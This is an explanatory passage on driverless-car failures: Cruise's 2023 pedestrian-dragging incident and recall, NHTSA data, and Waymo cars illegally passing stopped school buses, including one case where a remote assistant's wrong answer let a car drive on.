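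In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but still made contact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose between responses such as pulling over and staying put, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side collision, so after an initial stop the car tried to pull over out of traffic and pulled the person forward.

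Pulling over was a fixed response that is sensible after many minor collisions, but the software had misread this one. If the car did not register that somebody was underneath it, giving the pedestrian's safety more weight or adding a hard constraint against moving would probably not have helped. Cruise updated the collision detection software, which was running on 950 vehicles, and reported that an updated car would have stayed still.

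NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, suggests that such collisions were rare. Among 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

The most recent case, Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, is almost the reverse of the broken-down lorry. A car should normally find a way round a stationary vehicle, but it must not pass a school bus that is showing its stop signals. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes by January 2026 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Waymo had announced a software recall in December, but the Austin violations continued. Waymo said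 its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. NHTSA is investigating why and has not yet reached a conclusion.

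Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on one incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A stricter rule against passing school buses would probably not have prevented this, because the car had stopped as it should and drove on only after the assistant indicated that the rule did not apply.
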